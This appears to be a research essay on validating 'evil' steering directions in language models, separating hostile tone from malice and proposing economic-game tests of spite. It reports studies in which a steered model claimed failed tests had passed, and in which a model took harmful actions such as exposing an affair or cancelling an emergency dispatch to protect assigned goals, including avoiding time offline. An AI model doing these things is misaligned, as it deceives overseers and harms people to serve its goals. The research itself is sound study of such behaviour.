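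Doubling the push stopped the cheating altogether, but because the model no longer registered test failures. In 13 of 20 episodes, it reported that a test had passed just after receiving a message that the test had failed. Among runs without cheating, the share of replies that pointed out the contradiction in the tests fell from 99% at the moderate push to 10%.

Standard benchmarks gave only a faint sign of this. Scores fell by 3.7 points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam like MMLU, and by 5.8 on written maths problems, while instruction following was stable. The model also solved a version of the same coding task with consistent tests in all 20 episodes. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues point out that this check couldn't have revealed the problem, because on a solvable task the belief that the test has passed is usually correct.

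Multiple-choice tests are especially likely to miss damage from steering, because a score based on one chosen letter changes only if steering moves a wrong option ahead of the right one. A written answer has hundreds of tokens, and each becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors can build up. Suppose steering gives each token an independent 0.5% chance of sending the text off course. A one-letter answer would stay on course 99.5% of the time, but a 300-token answer would do so only about 22% of the time (0.995³⁰⁰). Real errors aren't independent, and models sometimes correct themselves, but a developer who tested only single letters couldn't tell whether errors build up in longer answers.

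The damage from steering can be much larger than the benefit. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) reports a test on Llama 3.1 8B in which steering improved the targeted behaviour by 8.4 points but reduced general usefulness by 29.1 points. The paper attributes much of the loss to a change in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Steering had shifted attention away from the tokens that mattered. Keeping only the part of the vector that disturbed attention least preserved 7.4 points of the gain and reduced the loss to 6.0 points. Much of a steering vector's effect on a model may therefore be unnecessary for changing the trait.

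A judge's coherence ratings help in evaluating written answers, but they are often too generous to distinguish one intervention from another. When Razdan and Balamurugan compared their method with a version without the filter, 872 of the 960 answers got the top mark for coherence. Average trait scores did not clearly differ either, although the wording differed in 285 of the 480 pairs of answers. Reading a sample of paired answers side by side would show changes that neither score reflects.

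Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues recommend testing a steered model on tasks where success depends on noticing failure. Steering away from evil needs a similar test. Ablation in the toy case made an evil activation and an ordinary one identical, so a model corrected this way at every token might have trouble recognising malice in what it reads, such as a threatening letter a user asks about. The developer could have the steered and unsteered models sort threatening letters from merely rude ones and compare their answers. If the steered model does worse, correcting only the tokens it writes may help, because the activations on the letter's tokens are then left unedited.

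## Hostile tone versus valuing others' harm

Researchers build the evil direction by subtracting a model's activations on kind answers from its activations on villainous ones. These answers usually differ in tone too, so the direction can reflect rudeness as well as malice.

### How tone enters the direction

Suppose that malice and hostile tone lie on two axes at right angles, and that the direction contains twice as much tone as malice:

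*v* = malice + 2 × hostile tone = (1, 2), with a length of √5.

A polite answer that recommends something cruel might have the activation (3, 0), which projects to 3/√5, or about 1.34. A rude but harmless answer with the activation (0, 3) projects to 6/√5, or about 2.68. The harmless answer scores twice as high, so any threshold low enough to flag the cruel one also flags the harmless one.

Steering with this direction has a similar problem. Each unit subtracted removes about 0.45 units of malice and 0.89 units of hostile tone. Because the hostile tone fades faster than the malice, a developer who judges progress by tone will stop too early.

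Real extraction data may contain a lot of hostile tone. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025), a study by researchers at Tencent and Sun Yat-Sen University, had leading models play characters ranging from moral paragons to villains. The portrayals became less faithful as the characters became less moral. The models had most trouble with deceitful and manipulative characters, and often replaced subtle malevolence with open aggression. Models with heavy safety training did particularly badly. The common definition of evil, which *Steering at the Source* (2026) also uses, includes manipulation and satisfaction from human pain, but a safety-trained model told to be evil may mostly produce insults and threats.

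Telling the judge to ignore tone may not help much. The post *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* reports that models asked to rate profane answers only on their content were still biased against them.

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) claims that persona directions encode dispositions rather than surface style. It extracts directions for eight traits in four opposing pairs: evil and nurturing, callous and supportive, hostile and patient, arrogant and diplomatic. Although the researchers extracted the opposites separately, steering with them had roughly mirror-image effects on hostility, emotional attunement and coherence. This is good evidence that the directions do more than disrupt the model. But steering that only made the model sound warmer would also lower its hostility score and raise its attunement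 score, so the directions may still encode only style.

### Evil and rudeness during training

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions for both "evil" and "impolite", so their study is useful for examining the tone problem. Some of their results suggest that the two directions overlap, but others suggest that they are distinct.

The researchers tracked the directions through OLMo's pretraining on a two-dimensional map that preserved the distances between the vectors as well as possible. The evil and impolite directions moved along parallel paths, and they suggest that the two representations may be intertwined. The flattery direction stayed close to where it started, so not every direction moved this way.

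The prompts may explain part of the overlap. The rude version of their character Alex has no patience for pleasantries, while the polite version takes great care with other people's feelings. The harmless Alex in the evil contrast is also thoughtful and supportive. Both directions therefore point away from a considerate man. Suppose that evil (*e*), rudeness (*r*) and kindness (*k*) were three perpendicular vectors of length 1. The two directions would be *e* − *k* and *r* − *k*, and their cosine similarity would be

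(*e* − *k*) · (*r* − *k*) / (√2 × √2) = 1/2.

Evil and rudeness would look closely related even though they had nothing in common. This is another reason to use an indifferent character as the opposite.

The next stages of training give some evidence that the directions differ. OLMo first went through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate polite example answers. This weakened steering towards impoliteness but not towards evil. Evil steering appeared to get stronger, though Moskvoretskii and colleagues doubt the increase was real. Evil steering weakened only in the following stage, when the model learned from preferences against harmful content. If the evil direction worked mainly by making the text rude, the polite examples should have weakened its effect too.

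This is decent evidence that rudeness isn't the main component, but a villain can sound hostile without being rude. One of the evil instructions describes Alex as speaking with "a quiet malice", using words chosen to wound. Polite training examples might do little to suppress that kind of hostility.

In Apertus, early rudeness vectors kept more of their effect on the chat version than early evil vectors did, but the researchers steered with a coefficient of 0.7 for rudeness and 0.3 for evil. The difference may therefore come as much from the steering strength as from the traits.

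The directions extracted from stories are more informative about tone. The instructions for the example stories specified plain, everyday language and a matter-of-fact tone, with no dramatic or emotional phrasing. In one story, a woman scrolls through a friend's saved passwords and considers spreading rumours or stealing the friend's identity. The direction extracted with such examples still worked in all three formats, so extracting a working evil direction evidently doesn't require a dramatic voice. The style wasn't perfectly plain, though, since the woman also has "a sly smile".

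### Which motives the evil answers contain

Even if the evil direction contains more than tone, the rest could be any of several motives. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had a language model label the evil answers with Baumeister's four roots of evil. Sadism became more common early in OLMo's pretraining, and it also became more common during Apertus's pretraining. Threatened egotism and idealism were rare throughout, which the researchers attribute partly to their extraction prompts.

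Threatened egotism covers attacks on people who have challenged the attacker, so its rarity could make vindictiveness harder to detect. If only 5% of the evil answers involved such attacks, any feature specific to them would appear in the average at a twentieth of its strength. A monitor built on this direction could easily miss a model that was normally harmless but attacked users who insulted it.

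A prompt about revenge doesn't guarantee a vengeful answer. In one test, the model was asked to continue a sentence about Alex getting revenge on somebody who had hurt him deeply. With evil steering, it wrote that Alex tortures and murders for fun and feels no remorse, which got an evil score of 94.8. This is sadism rather than revenge, since Alex would presumably do it even if nobody had hurt him. The answer also describes a character's motives, which a model can do without making any choice of its own.

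The mix of motives also depends on which format the researchers used to extract the direction. Instrumental evil was the most common motive in OLMo's steered answers with every format, but the direction from descriptions produced more threatened egotism, and the one from dialogues produced more idealism and very little sadism. In Apertus, the direction from dialogues produced more sadism and threatened egotism. A developer who wanted a direction for sadism therefore couldn't rely on the same format in both models.

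These findings depend on the labels, which the researchers checked against human labels on a very small set of answers:

| Root of evil | Cases according to humans | Cases the language model also found | Cases it added wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental evil | 13 | 9 | 2 |
| Idealism | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Sadism | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Threatened egotism | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The language model found all six cases of sadism, which is encouraging, but it could still miss up to 39% of cases in general. There were only two cases of threatened egotism, too few to judge how well the labelling works for that category. The model missed three of the seven cases of idealism, so idealism may be somewhat less rare than the labels suggest. The early growth of sadism is more convincing because it appeared in two models, although both results used the same kind of labelling.

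### Preferences that change with the character

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, took a different approach and extracted a direction from choices. They showed Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time and asked each model to complete one. The pool had 6,000 tasks, including maths problems, ordinary chat requests and harmful requests. From the choices they calculated a utility *μ* for each task, which is higher for tasks the model tends to pick. They then fitted

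*μ̂* = *w · x* + *b*,

where *x* is the activation at the end of the request and *w* is what they call the preference vector. Its predictions for new tasks correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

The models made these choices as ordinary assistants, without a persona prompt. The researchers then told them to be Damien Kross, a man who enjoys suffering and treats cruelty as an end in itself. He likes to help with threats and sabotage, and constructive tasks disgust him. This prompt describes someone who values harm for its own sake more clearly than most of the standard evil instructions do.

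The researchers tested whether the preference vector followed the change of character by rewriting 500 harmful requests as harmless ones on the same subjects. They had the model read a finished answer to each request as if it had written the answer itself, then compared the predicted utilities. In Gemma, the harmful version scored 4.52 lower than the harmless one for the ordinary assistant, but 1.15 higher for Kross. A comparison model, which only encoded the text of the conversation, scored the harmful version lower in both cases (by 3.23 and 1.01), so the reversal seems to reflect more than the presence of a villainous prompt. The reversal was also fairly fragile, since the gap only narrowed when the researchers took the reading at the end of the request or used Qwen.

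The vector also predicted some of Kross's actual choices. His utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, so a vector that represented only the assistant's tastes should have predicted them badly. This vector did clearly better. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with his utilities, though that accounts for only about 6% of the variation in his preferences.

Steering had a much larger effect. The researchers added the vector to the words describing one task and subtracted it from the words describing the other. Reversing the signs changed the ordinary assistant's probability of choosing a given task from about 1% to 99%. With the Kross prompt, the range was about 6% to 94%, and steering could make the model choose helpful tasks as readily as harmful ones. The vector therefore seems to mark an option as the one to choose, whatever the option is.

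Adding the vector during open-ended answers raised Kross's evil score from 3.14 to 4.9, on a scale with a minimum of 1, but left the ordinary assistant's at 1.02. Some of the rise probably came from overcoming refusals. For example, when the researchers asked Kross what makes a meaningful life, the unsteered model refused to play a sadist and recommended empathy, while the steered model praised "a perfectly timed misfortune". Testing the vector only on the ordinary assistant would have missed its connection to evil.

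Gilg and colleagues argue that the vector does more than make the model follow its persona prompt more closely, because steering could make Kross choose helpful tasks, which his prompt tells him to hate. This is a good argument about the vector. But Kross's preference for harmful tasks without steering comes from a prompt that lists some of those tasks by name, so it isn't evidence that the model has a malicious preference of its own.

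The utilities also don't show whether a character enjoys harm or hates helping. They only measure how tasks compare, so adding the same number to every utility changes nothing. A character who wants to hurt people might give harmful tasks a value of 5 and helpful ones 0, and would make the same choices as one who merely resents helping and gives them 0 and −5. Including neutral tasks would give a reference point, although a character who resents being useful might resent those too.

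A model's choices don't depend on the preference vector alone. Removing it from Gemma's activations left 98–99% of choices the same, while removing a random direction left only 75–96% the same. In Qwen, the vector predicted choices well, but steering with it hardly changed them. Erasing one such direction would therefore be a poor way to stop a model from preferring harm.

### Harm as the price of a goal

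A model can choose to harm people very often without valuing harm. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct a goal that it could achieve only by doing something harmful. The 14 goals ranged from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths. The 18 harms included revealing a person's private affair unless they met a demand, and cancelling an emergency dispatch so that someone died. Pairing each goal with each harm gave 252 conflicts.

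The researchers first had the model compare goals with goals and harms with harms, which gave a score for the importance of each goal (*G*) and the severity of each harm (*H*). They then measured how strongly the model favoured the harmful action in each conflict and fitted

*D* ≈ *α* + *β*_G *G* − *β*_H *H*.

Here *D* is the difference between the model's logits for the harmful action and for refusing. The formula explained about 56% of the variation in conflicts left out of the fit. Allowing the effect of a goal to depend on the harm improved the formula's accuracy only slightly.

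Malice depends on whether the model gives harm a positive or negative value. The model was more willing to do harm when the goal was more important, and less willing when the harm was more severe. It behaved like an agent that gives harm a negative value. If such an agent values a goal at 5 and the harm at −3, it should do the harm, but if the goal is worth only 2, it should refuse. An agent that valued the harm at +3 would act in both cases, and would do the harm even without a goal.

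The ordinary model often acted harmfully under these conditions. In one version, it gave a one-letter answer before calling a tool to carry out its decision. It took the harmful action almost every time in 135 conflicts and almost never in 62. Many people might defend its choices in some of the 135, since one of the goals was to save a hundred lives. Counting harmful actions would still make the model look malicious in more than half of the conflicts.

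The harm rate also changed with the form of the answer. In 94 fictional conflicts, the model chose harm 47.8% of the time when it described its next action in a sentence and 73.8% when it had to make a tool call. In a simulated mailbox where it had to find the relevant facts itself, the rate was 2.8%, mostly because 84% of the runs ended without either the harmful action or a refusal. Differences like these can be explained without assuming that the model became more or less malicious.

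Jaipersaud and Creager tested one model and didn't measure persona directions. Still, their results suggest that anyone looking for malice in activations needs cases where the harmful choice doesn't help achieve any other goal. Otherwise the direction they find may represent how important that goal is, or how willing the model is to trade one harm for another.

### Crossing tone with choice

A better experiment would vary the wording and the choice separately. For example, a manager might have two work schedules that suit the business equally well, but know that one would make an employee miss his daughter's wedding. She could choose either schedule and announce it politely or rudely.

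| | Kind choice | Cruel choice |
|---|---|---|
| Polite wording | "You have Saturday off. I hope you enjoy the day." | "You are working on Saturday. I hope you understand." |
| Rude wording | "You have Saturday off, so stop moaning." | "You are working on Saturday, so stop moaning." |

The model reads each version as its own answer to a prompt that describes the manager's situation. Researchers would need many such situations and should match the answers for length. They could also end all four versions with the same neutral sentence and average the activations over that sentence only, so that the activations being compared come from identical words.

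Let *PK* be the average activation for polite wording with a kind choice, *PC* for polite and cruel, *RK* for rude and kind, and *RC* for rude and cruel. The tone direction is the average effect of changing only the wording:

*t* = ½ [(*RK* − *PK*) + (*RC* − *PC*)].

The effect of changing only the choice is

*m* = ½ [(*PC* − *PK*) + (*RC* − *RK*)].

An existing evil direction *v* can then have its tone component removed in the same way as in ablation:

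*v*′ = *v* − (*v · t* / ‖*t*‖²) *t*.

In the example with two axes, *t* is (0, 3) and *v* is (1, 2), so *v*′ = (1, 2) − (0, 2) = (1, 0). The polite but cruel answer now projects to 3 and the rude but kind answer to 0.

The table shows the projections predicted by different hypotheses about the original direction. The hypothesis in the last row is that the model has a single representation of a villain, which becomes active only when an answer is both rude and cruel.

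| What the direction represents | Polite, kind | Polite, cruel | Rude, kind | Rude, cruel | After removing tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile tone | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | Nothing remains |
| Malice and twice as much tone | 0 | 1.34 | 2.68 | 4.02 | Only the cruel choices score |
| Malice | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | No change |
| A villain who is both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Nothing remains |

The score of the rude but kind answer distinguishes a pure tone direction from a villain direction, since it is 3 under the tone hypothesis and 0 under the villain hypothesis. The removal step eliminates both directions, so its result can't distinguish them. Researchers should therefore report the four original scores as well as the result after removal.

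In a real model, the directions for malice and tone may not be perpendicular. If their cosine similarity is 0.6, removing tone also removes part of malice. A polite cruel answer with 3 units of malice would then score 3 × √(1 − 0.6²) = 2.4. The signal would be weaker but still usable, and a rude kind answer would still score 0.

A high score for both cruel answers would show that the direction responds to harmful choices, but not that it represents valuing harm. To test this, the researchers could add a version in which the cruel schedule saves the company money. A direction for harm in general should respond about equally to both versions, while a direction for valuing harm should respond more strongly when the cruel schedule saves no money, because savings then can't explain the manager's choice. To separate malice from indifference, they should also include a manager who picks a schedule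 at random without caring about the wedding.

The test so far only covers what the direction detects. To test steering, the researchers should add *v*′ while the model chooses between fixed options that don't require it to write anything hostile. If the original direction contained only tone, nothing useful will be left in *v*′, and it should change the choices no more than a random vector does. If malice remains, the model should choose the harmful option more often while staying polite. The researchers should also steer with the tone direction *t* alone. If this also makes the model choose harm, tone and harmful choice are connected inside the model, and a monitor that responds to rudeness may be more useful than it first seems.

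The result should be a count of harmful choices rather than a judge's rating, because the two can differ, as they did in Sun and Zhang's trust games.

### Role-playing malice and having it

One objection is that a language model can't value harm separately from playing a character who does. It was trained to predict text, including the words and decisions of fictional villains, so when it writes a cruel choice, it is predicting what some character would choose. The model loses nothing by accepting a penalty in a game, and there may be no preference beyond the character's for an experiment to find.

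Gilg's results support part of this argument. The same preference vector could steer both the assistant and the sadist, and the researchers found no clear sign of a single underlying set of preferences shared by every character. The two characters seem to differ in which options they like.

A character can also persist after the instruction to play it is gone. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that were fine-tuned on an evil character's answers and kept showing the trait even when the prompts were harmless or only weakly related to it. If a model always plays a villain, including when it controls real tools, the harm to its victims is the same as if it were not playing a role.

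A model could also learn one representation for a villain's whole character, including both malice and menace, because fictional villains tend to threaten people as well as hurt them. Removing tone would then destroy the direction without isolating any malice, as in the last row of the table of predictions.

Much of this argument is right, but it doesn't make the tests useless. The spite weight *θ* describes choices, so a character can have one just as a person can. Whether the model has preferences behind the character is a separate question. A developer can test whether the model still makes harmful choices without a villain prompt, in polite answers, or when the harm serves no other goal. A model that behaves cruelly only when a user asks for a villain is much less worrying than one that does so when a user asks for a work schedule.

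There is also some evidence that playing a villain for one conversation differs from becoming misaligned through training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* gave a questionnaire about moral values to models playing eight toxic characters. The characters consistently gave low scores to care and fairness, and some gave the highest possible scores to loyalty, authority or purity. None reproduced the profile of models fine-tuned on insecure code. Eight characters can't represent every possible villain, and a questionnaire measures only what a model says it values, but the result suggests that a prompted villain is an imperfect substitute for a misaligned model.

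Gilg and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained Qwen to take on a sadistic persona. They used 1,485 examples, half from a sadistic persona and half from bad medical and financial advice. The trained model picked the harmful task in 78% of comparisons. But the ordinary assistant's preference vector had a correlation of only −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and a vector fitted to the sadist had a correlation of 0.05 with the assistant's utilities. Vectors had transferred much better between prompted characters in Gemma. Since the Qwen model was also larger than the Gemma model, it isn't clear whether the training method or the choice of model caused the difference.

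A model can also be malicious without sounding menacing. The same study tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had trained to hide malice in advice that appeared helpful. Its preferences correlated at −0.14 with the ordinary model's, yet the ordinary model's preference vector predicted them with a correlation of 0.25. The prediction is too weak for a reliable monitor, but it shows that a direction extracted from choices can respond to a model whose malice is deliberately polite. Running the crossed test on this model, with the same answers from the ordinary Llama for comparison, would help check whether an evil direction can do so too.

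## Testing directions against spiteful choices in economic games

Choices in economic games affect each player's payoff, so these games can measure how much of its own payoff a model would give up to make someone else worse off. Researchers have already steered models in such games along directions for altruism, forgiveness and competitiveness, but in most of these games the model could not give up part of its payoff to harm another player.

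### Steering towards altruism

Sun and Zhang built their altruism direction from 50 moral dilemmas on subjects such as charitable giving and helping coworkers. Qwen 2.5-7B answered each dilemma under five altruistic and five self-interested instructions, and then played six games.

| Game | What the model decides |
|---|---|
| Dictator | How much of $100 to give to a player who has no say |
| Ultimatum | How much of $100 to offer to a player who can reject the deal, which leaves both with nothing |
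| Trust | How much of $100 to send to a player who receives three times as much and can return some |
| Apology | How much to pay a player whom it caused to lose $100 |
| Overfishing | How many fish to take from a shared lake, whose stock collapses if the two players take more than 100 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Whether to cooperate, when mutual cooperation pays moderately and mutual defection pays nothing |

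For each answer, Sun and Zhang had a judge rate its altruism from 0 to 100, projected its average activation onto the altruism direction, and recorded the decision, such as the number of dollars given. Before steering, altruistic instructions raised both the ratings and the projections.

Steering toward altruism also changed the model's decisions, raising the average amount it gave in the dictator game from $15 without steering to $55 with a coefficient of 3. Steering away from altruism made it slightly more selfish down to a coefficient of −2, but stronger steering made it offer more in the dictator and ultimatum games. At extreme coefficients, the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese or gave reasons that didn't match its choice, so these higher offers may come from confusion.

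The model's vocabulary suggests that the other end of the direction is economic self-interest. At a coefficient of −3, the model used the word "utility" 1.5 times per answer in the dictator game, compared with 0.2 times without steering. This fits the opposing instructions, which recommend self-interest and never mention hurting anyone. Subtracting this direction should move a model's spite weight *θ* towards zero, and there is no particular reason for it to go below zero.

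In the apology game, the judge's ratings tripled as the coefficient rose from 0 to 5, while the payments rose by only half. Ratings don't have to be proportional to dollars, but a developer who looked only at the ratings would overestimate the change in behaviour.

Sun and Zhang did not test random directions, so their results alone don't show that the extra $40 depended on altruism. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, ran more controls on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used two prompts that differed only in whether they called the model a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker, and looked for sparse-autoencoder features that differed between the two. Setting one group of these features to their "selfish" values under the generous prompt reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points. Doing the same to an equal number of features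 chosen at random from the remaining candidates reduced it by 0.6 points.

They then combined the useful features into a steering vector and tried it in other games. In the trust game, the model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% when steered towards generosity and 2.8% when steered away from it. The same vector hardly changed the model's answers to three number puzzles, so it wasn't simply making the model write larger numbers. Features that promote words about self-interest or fairness strongly affected how much the model gave, while features that promote words such as "hate" and "sad" had little effect. This is some evidence that emotional wording and stingy choices depend on different features, at least in this model and this game.

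### Forgiveness and expectations of others

When Sun and Zhang steered the model towards forgiveness, the gap between its forgiving words and unforgiving choices appeared in the trust games, in its choice of partner, and in a punishment game. The punishment game comes closer to testing spite than anything in the altruism set. Each player receives $25 from a shared pool, and then the other player takes an extra $15. The model can pay $5 to make the other player lose $15.

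A chooser who cares only about the two payoffs should pay if −5 − 15*θ* is positive, which requires a *θ* below −1/3. But a model could also pay out of envy, because it has $25 and the other player has $40, and paying reduces the gap from $15 to $5. It could also pay out of revenge or a wish to enforce fair shares, because the other player broke a rule. A higher rate of paying would not distinguish these motives. Steering the other way wouldn't isolate revenge either, because the unforgiving instructions recommend accountability, healthy scepticism and protection from future harm.

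Sun and Zhang also built directions for what the model expects of other players. They rewrote the games so that the model predicted how much the other player would give it, or whether that player would forgive it. Steering along these new directions changed the predictions more, and more reliably in the intended way, than steering along the directions for the model's own altruism or forgiveness. The model therefore seems to represent its own generosity at least partly separately from the generosity of others.

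Choices in most of these games depend on both a player's motives and what the player expects the other to do. A player may offer half of $100 in the ultimatum game out of generosity or for fear that a lower offer would be rejected. Likewise, steering along an evil direction might make a model predict hostility and attack first. A test of malice should use a victim who can't act, and should also ask the steered model to predict what the other player would do in its position.

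### Why giving nothing and rejecting an offer are poor tests

In the dictator game, suppose the model gives *g* dollars. Its utility is

(100 − *g*) + *θg* = 100 − (1 − *θ*)*g*,

which is highest at *g* = 0 for every *θ* below 1. A fairly kind chooser with *θ* = 0.5, an indifferent one with *θ* = 0 and a vicious one with *θ* = −2 all keep the whole $100. The other player starts with nothing, so even the vicious chooser has nothing to destroy. The formula also never predicts a gift of $55, since a chooser with *θ* above 1 should give everything away. Sharing somewhere near the middle probably reflects a norm of fairness instead.

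A choice between two fixed splits can also fail to separate greed from competitiveness. In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3 8B towards competitiveness, which they described as seeking an advantage over others even if the absolute result is somewhat worse. They fitted a coefficient for how far competitiveness explained the model's choices. It was 0.256 without steering, 0.388 with an ordinary steering vector and about 0.45 with their own method, which picks a direction to suit each input. Just telling the model to imagine being competitive raised it to 0.578. But they describe the game as zero-sum. If the two payoffs always add up to the same total, every dollar the model gains is a dollar the other player loses, so greed and competitiveness favour the same split.

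Rejecting a greedy offer in an ultimatum game costs the responder money and destroys the proposer's, but the responder may be returning an unkind act, as Levine's model allows, and have no wish to hurt anyone else.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that their model's rejections have more to do with fairness than with malice. Steering towards generosity raised the minimum offer the model would accept. If rejections came from a negative *θ*, making the model kinder should have made it accept lower offers. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compared four families of models with human players, and all except DeepSeek were willing to accept lower offers than humans were. The other three families may be less spiteful than humans, give less weight to fairness or give more weight to money.

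Researchers could have a computer draw the offer at random, so the proposer isn't responsible for it. A responder who only wanted to retaliate for an unkind act should then accept. An envious responder might still reject $3 out of $10 because the other player gets $7, so even this version doesn't isolate spite.

### Burning other people's money

Economists have designed games in which people can pay to destroy someone else's earnings. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) had 116 people play in groups of four. The players first won money by betting, and two in each group openly received extra money because of where their surnames came in the alphabet. Everyone could then "burn" the others' money at a price of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 or 0.25 units per unit burned.

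Of these players, 62.5% burned something, and the average player lost 48.7% of their earnings to burning. Zizzo and Oswald had expected the highest price to stop most of the burning. Someone with a fixed *θ* gains from burning whenever *θ* is below minus the price. Levine's "normal" person, with a weight of −0.22 towards other normal people, should therefore burn at a price of 0.10 but not at 0.25. The average amount burned did fall at 0.25, but the share of people who burned anything didn't depend on the price, so a single stable weight evidently describes people only roughly.

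The victims were mostly the richest players. Players without an advantage especially targeted undeserved gifts, while some with an advantage burned other players' money because they expected to be burned themselves. One of them wrote, "So I fried them first". Envy, beliefs about who deserved their money and expected retaliation therefore all contributed. *Fear the evil eye*, a working paper on a similar experiment, reduced the retaliation motive by carrying out only one randomly chosen player's decisions, so nobody whose burning took effect could be burned in return. Almost 50% still burned. This kind of game can also be designed to study resentment. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) gave people 40 tokens that they could spend to reduce the bonuses of workers who had got their answers from a language model.

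Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, tried to remove the ordinary reasons for destroying another person's money. In their joy-of-destruction game, 40 students earned money by filling in questionnaires about advertisements, and each could destroy up to 80 cents of a partner's earnings per round. Doing so brought no gain and cost nothing. Students chose to destroy money in 8.5% of decisions in the open version, where partners could see exactly what had been done to them, and in 39.4% in the hidden version, where a random loss concealed most of the damage.

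A player's own earnings did not noticeably affect how much they destroyed, which counts against envy as an explanation. Abbink and Sadrieh mention two other explanations. Some players may have wanted to do better than their partner, and others may have expected destruction and retaliated in advance.

The game is also a flawed test of a language model because, when destruction is free, a chooser with *θ* = 0 is indifferent between the options and might destroy money half the time without any spite. The chooser should therefore have to pay to destroy money. *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (Abbink and Herrmann, 2009) used a one-shot version in which both players start with equal amounts and can pay to reduce each other's money.

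### Paying 1 to destroy 5

Varying the starting amounts can separate spite from envy. Suppose a model has 10 points and another player has 15. If the model gives up 1 point to destroy 5 of the other player's, it ends up with 9 and the other player with 10, which reduces its disadvantage from 5 to 1. If the model instead starts with 15 and the other player with 10, the same action leaves them with 14 and 5, which increases the model's lead from 5 to 9.

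Abbink and Sadrieh mention a theory by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike inequality in both directions. It gives the chooser a utility of

own payoff − *α* × (amount behind) − *β* × (amount ahead),

where neither *α* nor *β* is negative. From 10 against 15, paying changes this by −1 + 4*α*, so the chooser destroys if *α* is above 0.25. From 15 against 10, the change is −1 − 4*β*, which is always negative. With the spite weight, the threshold for *θ* is −0.2 in both cases, as before. The table shows the change in utility for four choosers.

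| Chooser | From 10 against 15 | From 15 against 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish (*θ* = 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Mildly spiteful (*θ* = −0.1) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Spiteful (*θ* = −0.4) | +1 | +1 |
| Dislikes inequality (*α* = 0.5, *β* = 0.25) | +1 | −2 |

A chooser who likes being ahead may also destroy the other player's money, even when the chooser starts with 15 and the other player with 10. Suppose the chooser's utility is own payoff + *κ* × (own payoff − other's payoff). Paying 1 to destroy 5 adds 4 to the lead, so it is worthwhile if *κ* is above 0.25. This formula ranks every pair of payoffs in the same order as a spite weight of −*κ*/(1 + *κ*), which is −0.2 when *κ* is 0.25. Therefore, no choice between amounts of money for two players can separate a wish to win by a larger margin from a wish for the other to lose. Researchers could include a kind of harm that gives the chooser no lead in anything,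 such as choosing a painful treatment for a patient when a painless one works equally well.

### Existing tests with language models

Several researchers have let language models pay to harm another player, but usually after someone had behaved badly. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), the model is told that it gave its partner 50 points, which the game doubled, and that the partner gave nothing back. It can then pay 6 points to remove 30 of the partner's, the same price as in the worked example. The model now has 50 points and the partner has 200, so envy and revenge are both reasons to pay. *Outraged AI* (2025) varies the price. The model sees a dictator divide 30 points and can reduce the dictator's earnings to zero by paying between 0 and 9 of its own 10 points. This measures willingness to punish unfairness, which a kind model could also have.

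A limited search found no study that steered a model along an evil, cruel or vindictive direction and then gave it choices where hurting somebody meant giving something up. Gilg and colleagues' work on the sadistic character Damien Kross is the nearest partial test, since it compares a direction with choices between harmful and harmless tasks. But Kross gave up nothing when he chose a harmful task, so his choices can't show how much he would give up to cause harm.

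### Directions and games for a validation study

A proper test would use directions for evil, cruelty, vindictiveness and impoliteness, all extracted from one model at one layer, scaled to the same length and applied with the same steering coefficients. The impoliteness direction would show whether a ruder manner alone changes the model's choices. An altruism direction would also be useful, because if it doesn't increase giving, the steering is probably too weak for the other results to mean much.

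They should also use at least 20 random directions of the same length, because a single one could have an unusually large or small effect. With 20, if the evil direction were no different from the random ones, it would have a 1 in 21 chance (about 5%) of having the largest effect.

The model should then make one-off choices about an anonymous person who can't respond and has done nothing to it. The evil instructions concern human victims, so an AI victim would need a separate test. If the price of destroying 5 of the person's points is *p*, paying is worthwhile when *θ* is below −*p*/5, so prices of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 correspond to thresholds of −0.1, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.8. The researchers should present every price twice, once with the model starting with 10 points and the person with 15, and once with those amounts swapped.

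To test vindictiveness, researchers can repeat the choices in two more versions. In the first, the other player has just taken 3 points from the model. In the second, a computer has moved the same 3 points at random. The payoffs are identical, so a response to being wronged should appear only in the first version.

The wording should be neutral, because words such as "attack" could make a steered model play a villain. Zizzo and Oswald's instructions used "eliminate" and avoided "burn". Each option should appear equally often as A and B, because steering can make the model favour one letter. The researchers can then read the probabilities of the two letters, as Zhang and colleagues did with dollar amounts, so no judge has to interpret the answer.

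### Checking that the model understands the choice

A selfish player has no reason to burn money, so those who do may have misunderstood the game. Zizzo and Oswald let people practise on screen, and in about half the 1998 sessions they also stressed aloud that nobody could gain by eliminating money. Among players who seemed to understand the game, 67% burned money without this reminder and 58% did with it. Misunderstanding may therefore explain some of the burning, but not most of it.

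Before the main test, the language model should answer questions about the game: how many points each player will have after each option, whether the other player can respond, and whether anyone gains from the points that disappear. Steering has to be on during these questions because it may damage the model's arithmetic. If accuracy falls at some steering coefficient, the researchers should discard all the results at that coefficient. Removing only the answers that look confused would let them decide which harmful choices count.

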